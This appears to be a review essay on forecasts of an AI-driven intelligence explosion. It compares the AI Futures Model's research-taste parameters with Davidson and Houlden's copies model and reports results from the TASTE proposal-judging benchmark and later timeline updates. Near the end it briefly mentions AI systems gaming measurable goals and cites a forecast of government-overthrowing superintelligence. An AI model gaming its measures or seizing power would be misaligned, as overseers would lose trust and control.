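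This probably overstates the gain from better taste. T is an average over everyone in the laboratory, but the best researchers often choose directions for the rest. Such a laboratory already benefits more from its best researchers' taste than the average suggests, so it has less to gain from giving everyone that taste. When a commentator raised this problem, the forecasters replied that they had meant to replace the average but had not got to it in time.

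### Taste beyond the human range

In the forecasters' model, an AI system's taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows by a given factor. Each standard deviation multiplies the value of its experiments by about 1.5.

The evidence that this multiplier stays constant comes from a survey of 12 people. The forecasters used the answers to estimate the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researchers, then divided it by the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. If extra ability mattered less near the top, this ratio would be well below 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top person was the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if the best of 100. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for people, though the sample is small.

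The survey provides no evidence about researchers better than the best human. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median is roughly three times as far from it as one at the 99.9th percentile, so the same rule gives 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median. The commentator had no idea whether such a researcher could find ideas 50 times as good. The forecasters replied that the model also has an upper limit on taste, which slows the gains, and that the simple rule is a good approximation only around the human range.

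Another commentator questioned whether taste can improve without experiments. On this view, researchers develop taste by seeing what works, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. Reading every textbook would then give an AI system a single, limited boost, though the commentator did not know how limited, and further gains would need new experiments. A compute shortage would therefore hold back taste as well as coding, which would make the 3.7-fold comparison less favourable to taste.

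A "taste-only singularity" is the forecasters' term for progress that keeps accelerating through better taste alone, with coding and hardware fixed. If each doubling of A doubles taste m times, this happens when m > β. The condition has the same form as λ > β, except that researchers get smarter rather than more numerous.

With Lifland's inputs, a taste-only singularity occurs in 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of the speedup from AI takes 20 per cent longer than the last, which corresponds to a ratio m/β of about 0.8. Growing hardware and better coding still contribute to progress. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives about five years after an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff.

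The model gives a 43 per cent chance that this transition takes less than three years. Lifland raises it to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those reasons are sensible, but Lifland did not calculate the size of the adjustment.

### Counting smarter researchers as extra copies

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden express every improvement in AI as the number of extra copies of the AI that would be equally useful. Their simulation starts with the scenario from the interviews, in which AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast.

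They give labour and experiment compute equal weight with σ = 1, and set λ at 0.6. The two kinds of extra labour then have different effects:

30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8

30 times the speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5

Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. The same labour spread across 900 copies at human speed would make it only 7.7 times as fast, because λ reduces the gain from extra copies but not from extra speed. Davidson and Houlden use a lower central estimate of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements by then.

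Whether progress then accelerates depends on r. The central value of 1.2 comes from a series of adjustments to an estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from the efficiency of training | 1.4 |
| Count gains in ability as well as extra copies | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 |
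| Stop the growth of the hardware available to each project | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The second row matters most for comparing copies with better researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a multiplier of 2, which lies between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without that multiplier, r would be 0.6 after the other adjustments, and progress would slow down. They also estimate that r is between 1 and 2 from efficiency gains alone, but that calculation leaves out the last three adjustments.

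The last major input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden put the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, partly by comparing AI training with human learning. A person processes much less data in a lifetime than current rules for training AI would recommend for a network the size of the brain, so even human learning may be far from the limit. They say this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

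The simulation gives a roughly 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress will. Because the simulation holds hardware fixed, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to hardware, software has to advance by six years' worth to deliver three years of overall progress.

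When they let AI gradually speed up research before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18 to 32 per cent. They attribute the rise to that version's more favourable inputs, including a higher r. The three-year result hardly changes, so it is more robust.

### Can many ordinary researchers equal a great one?

A reader objected that much of the progress would come from AI systems becoming more intelligent, and that no number of ordinary researchers could do the work of a much better one. Tadepalli makes the same objection.

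Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from greater intelligence, but replied that the conversion only needs to hold for small steps. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation better is as useful as three times as many researchers, and either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5, a researcher about 5.7 standard deviations better makes progress ten times as fast. In the model, this counts as roughly 500 times as many copies.

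Davidson conceded that 500 times as many real copies might never achieve such a speedup. The model unrealistically assumes that intelligence converts into copies and that extra copies help without limit, but he hopes these two assumptions roughly cancel out. They would if each step in intelligence keeps helping as much as the one before.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it changes what the forecast means, because most of the "copies" in the later stages of the simulation stand for greater intelligence. A laboratory that ran more copies of the same system without making it smarter should not expect three years of progress in one year.

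The size of each step is also uncertain. Davidson calculated that his inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute would make research four times as fast. Using a second method, based partly on a survey of laboratory researchers about the value of top experts, he got only 2.2 times. But an AI system more intelligent than any person might easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone before it. Davidson found this argument interesting and guessed that it would raise the estimate.

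### Testing AI on research proposals

Both forecasts rely on AI getting better at research decisions, so measuring how good it is now would help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them, assigning four to each proposal. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

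At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements that a researcher felt strongly about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher out of five, and estimated human agreement on those at 77 per cent.

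Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent, the highest of the models available in August 2026. Nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 scored only 48 per cent when it used little reasoning, and 69 per cent on pairs that addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it most directly, which the researchers had been instructed not to do.

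With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the gap between Fable 5 and people could be quite small or very large. The test also measures only agreement with experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which experts were right. The low agreement at the start raises a concern for the AI Futures Model too, since surveys of how much difference good taste makes may be unreliable if experienced people cannot agree on which project is better.

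AI may learn research taste more easily when experiments can show which choice was right. In preliminary results that P-Zero Research shared with the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. The same model scored close to chance on TASTE.

### Which inputs separate the forecasts

The two forecasting models differ less on how much extra copies speed up research than on whether progress then accelerates. A hundred times as many researchers of the same ability would make progress 4 times as fast with Davidson and Houlden's inputs, and 2.9 times as fast in the illustration based on the AI Futures Model. Davidson and Houlden's central value of r is 1.2, which is above the threshold for acceleration on fixed hardware, while the corresponding ratio for taste in the AI Futures Model is about 0.8, which is below it. Most of the difference between these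 ratios comes from assumptions about how quickly AI becomes a better researcher and how much harder ideas become to find.

The forecasters' own revisions show how much these inputs matter. Their previous model, published with the scenario *AI 2027*, effectively set β to zero, as Romer had, but the forecasters had not noticed this assumption. In December 2025 they corrected it and made other changes, which made the median date for a superhuman coder up to five years later. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, about two of those years came from a smaller effect from early automation, including the correction for diminishing returns, and about one more came from adding experiment compute.

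New evidence has since moved the dates forward again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026 the group began to extrapolate the speedup that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that it was 2 times and would have to reach 20, and that the gain above 1 doubled every five months:

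log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

The inputs are again partly judgements. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months, but Kokotajlo set the doubling time at five months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought progress was slower. If AI now makes programmers only 4 per cent faster, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months. Two other methods gave him almost the same date as the first, which he saw as some reason for confidence. However, he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that existing views could have influenced such choices.

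The same update lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress after full automation, because it included the time needed to train new models. But Lifland also raised the value of top human taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median, and assumed that AI taste improves about a tenth faster than in the earlier version. Kokotajlo already used a rate of improvement about 30 per cent higher than Lifland's new one. Two people using the same equations can therefore reach different conclusions about whether progress will accelerate.

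Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose work includes several of the early estimates of r, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent, and considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. That is still much earlier than the date suggested in Patel's older interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, where the title of the opening section referred to human-level AI being another three decades away.

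Erdil traces most of the disagreement to how far AI can improve itself with a fixed amount of hardware and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks that AI's present limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, will mostly disappear once research accelerates. Erdil finds the evidence for a long run of self-improvement too weak to give it a high probability. In an earlier paper, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that self-improvement would raise software efficiency more than tenfold, while Davidson and Houlden assume that at least a millionfold gain is possible. If improvements ran out after a tenfold gain, even a high initial r would not produce ten years of progress in one year.

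Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, disputes that data will be a firm limit. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the main phase of training than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering it more carefully and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers could do.

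Patel also argues that AI research has many measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it learns a new video game. AI researchers could then learn from their results, and their poor scores on TASTE would matter less. The critic Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that an AI system cannot game. If she is right, people will still have to make many of the decisions that TASTE tests, and extra copies will have to wait for them.

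Others expect even faster progress than Patel does. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to that summary, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.
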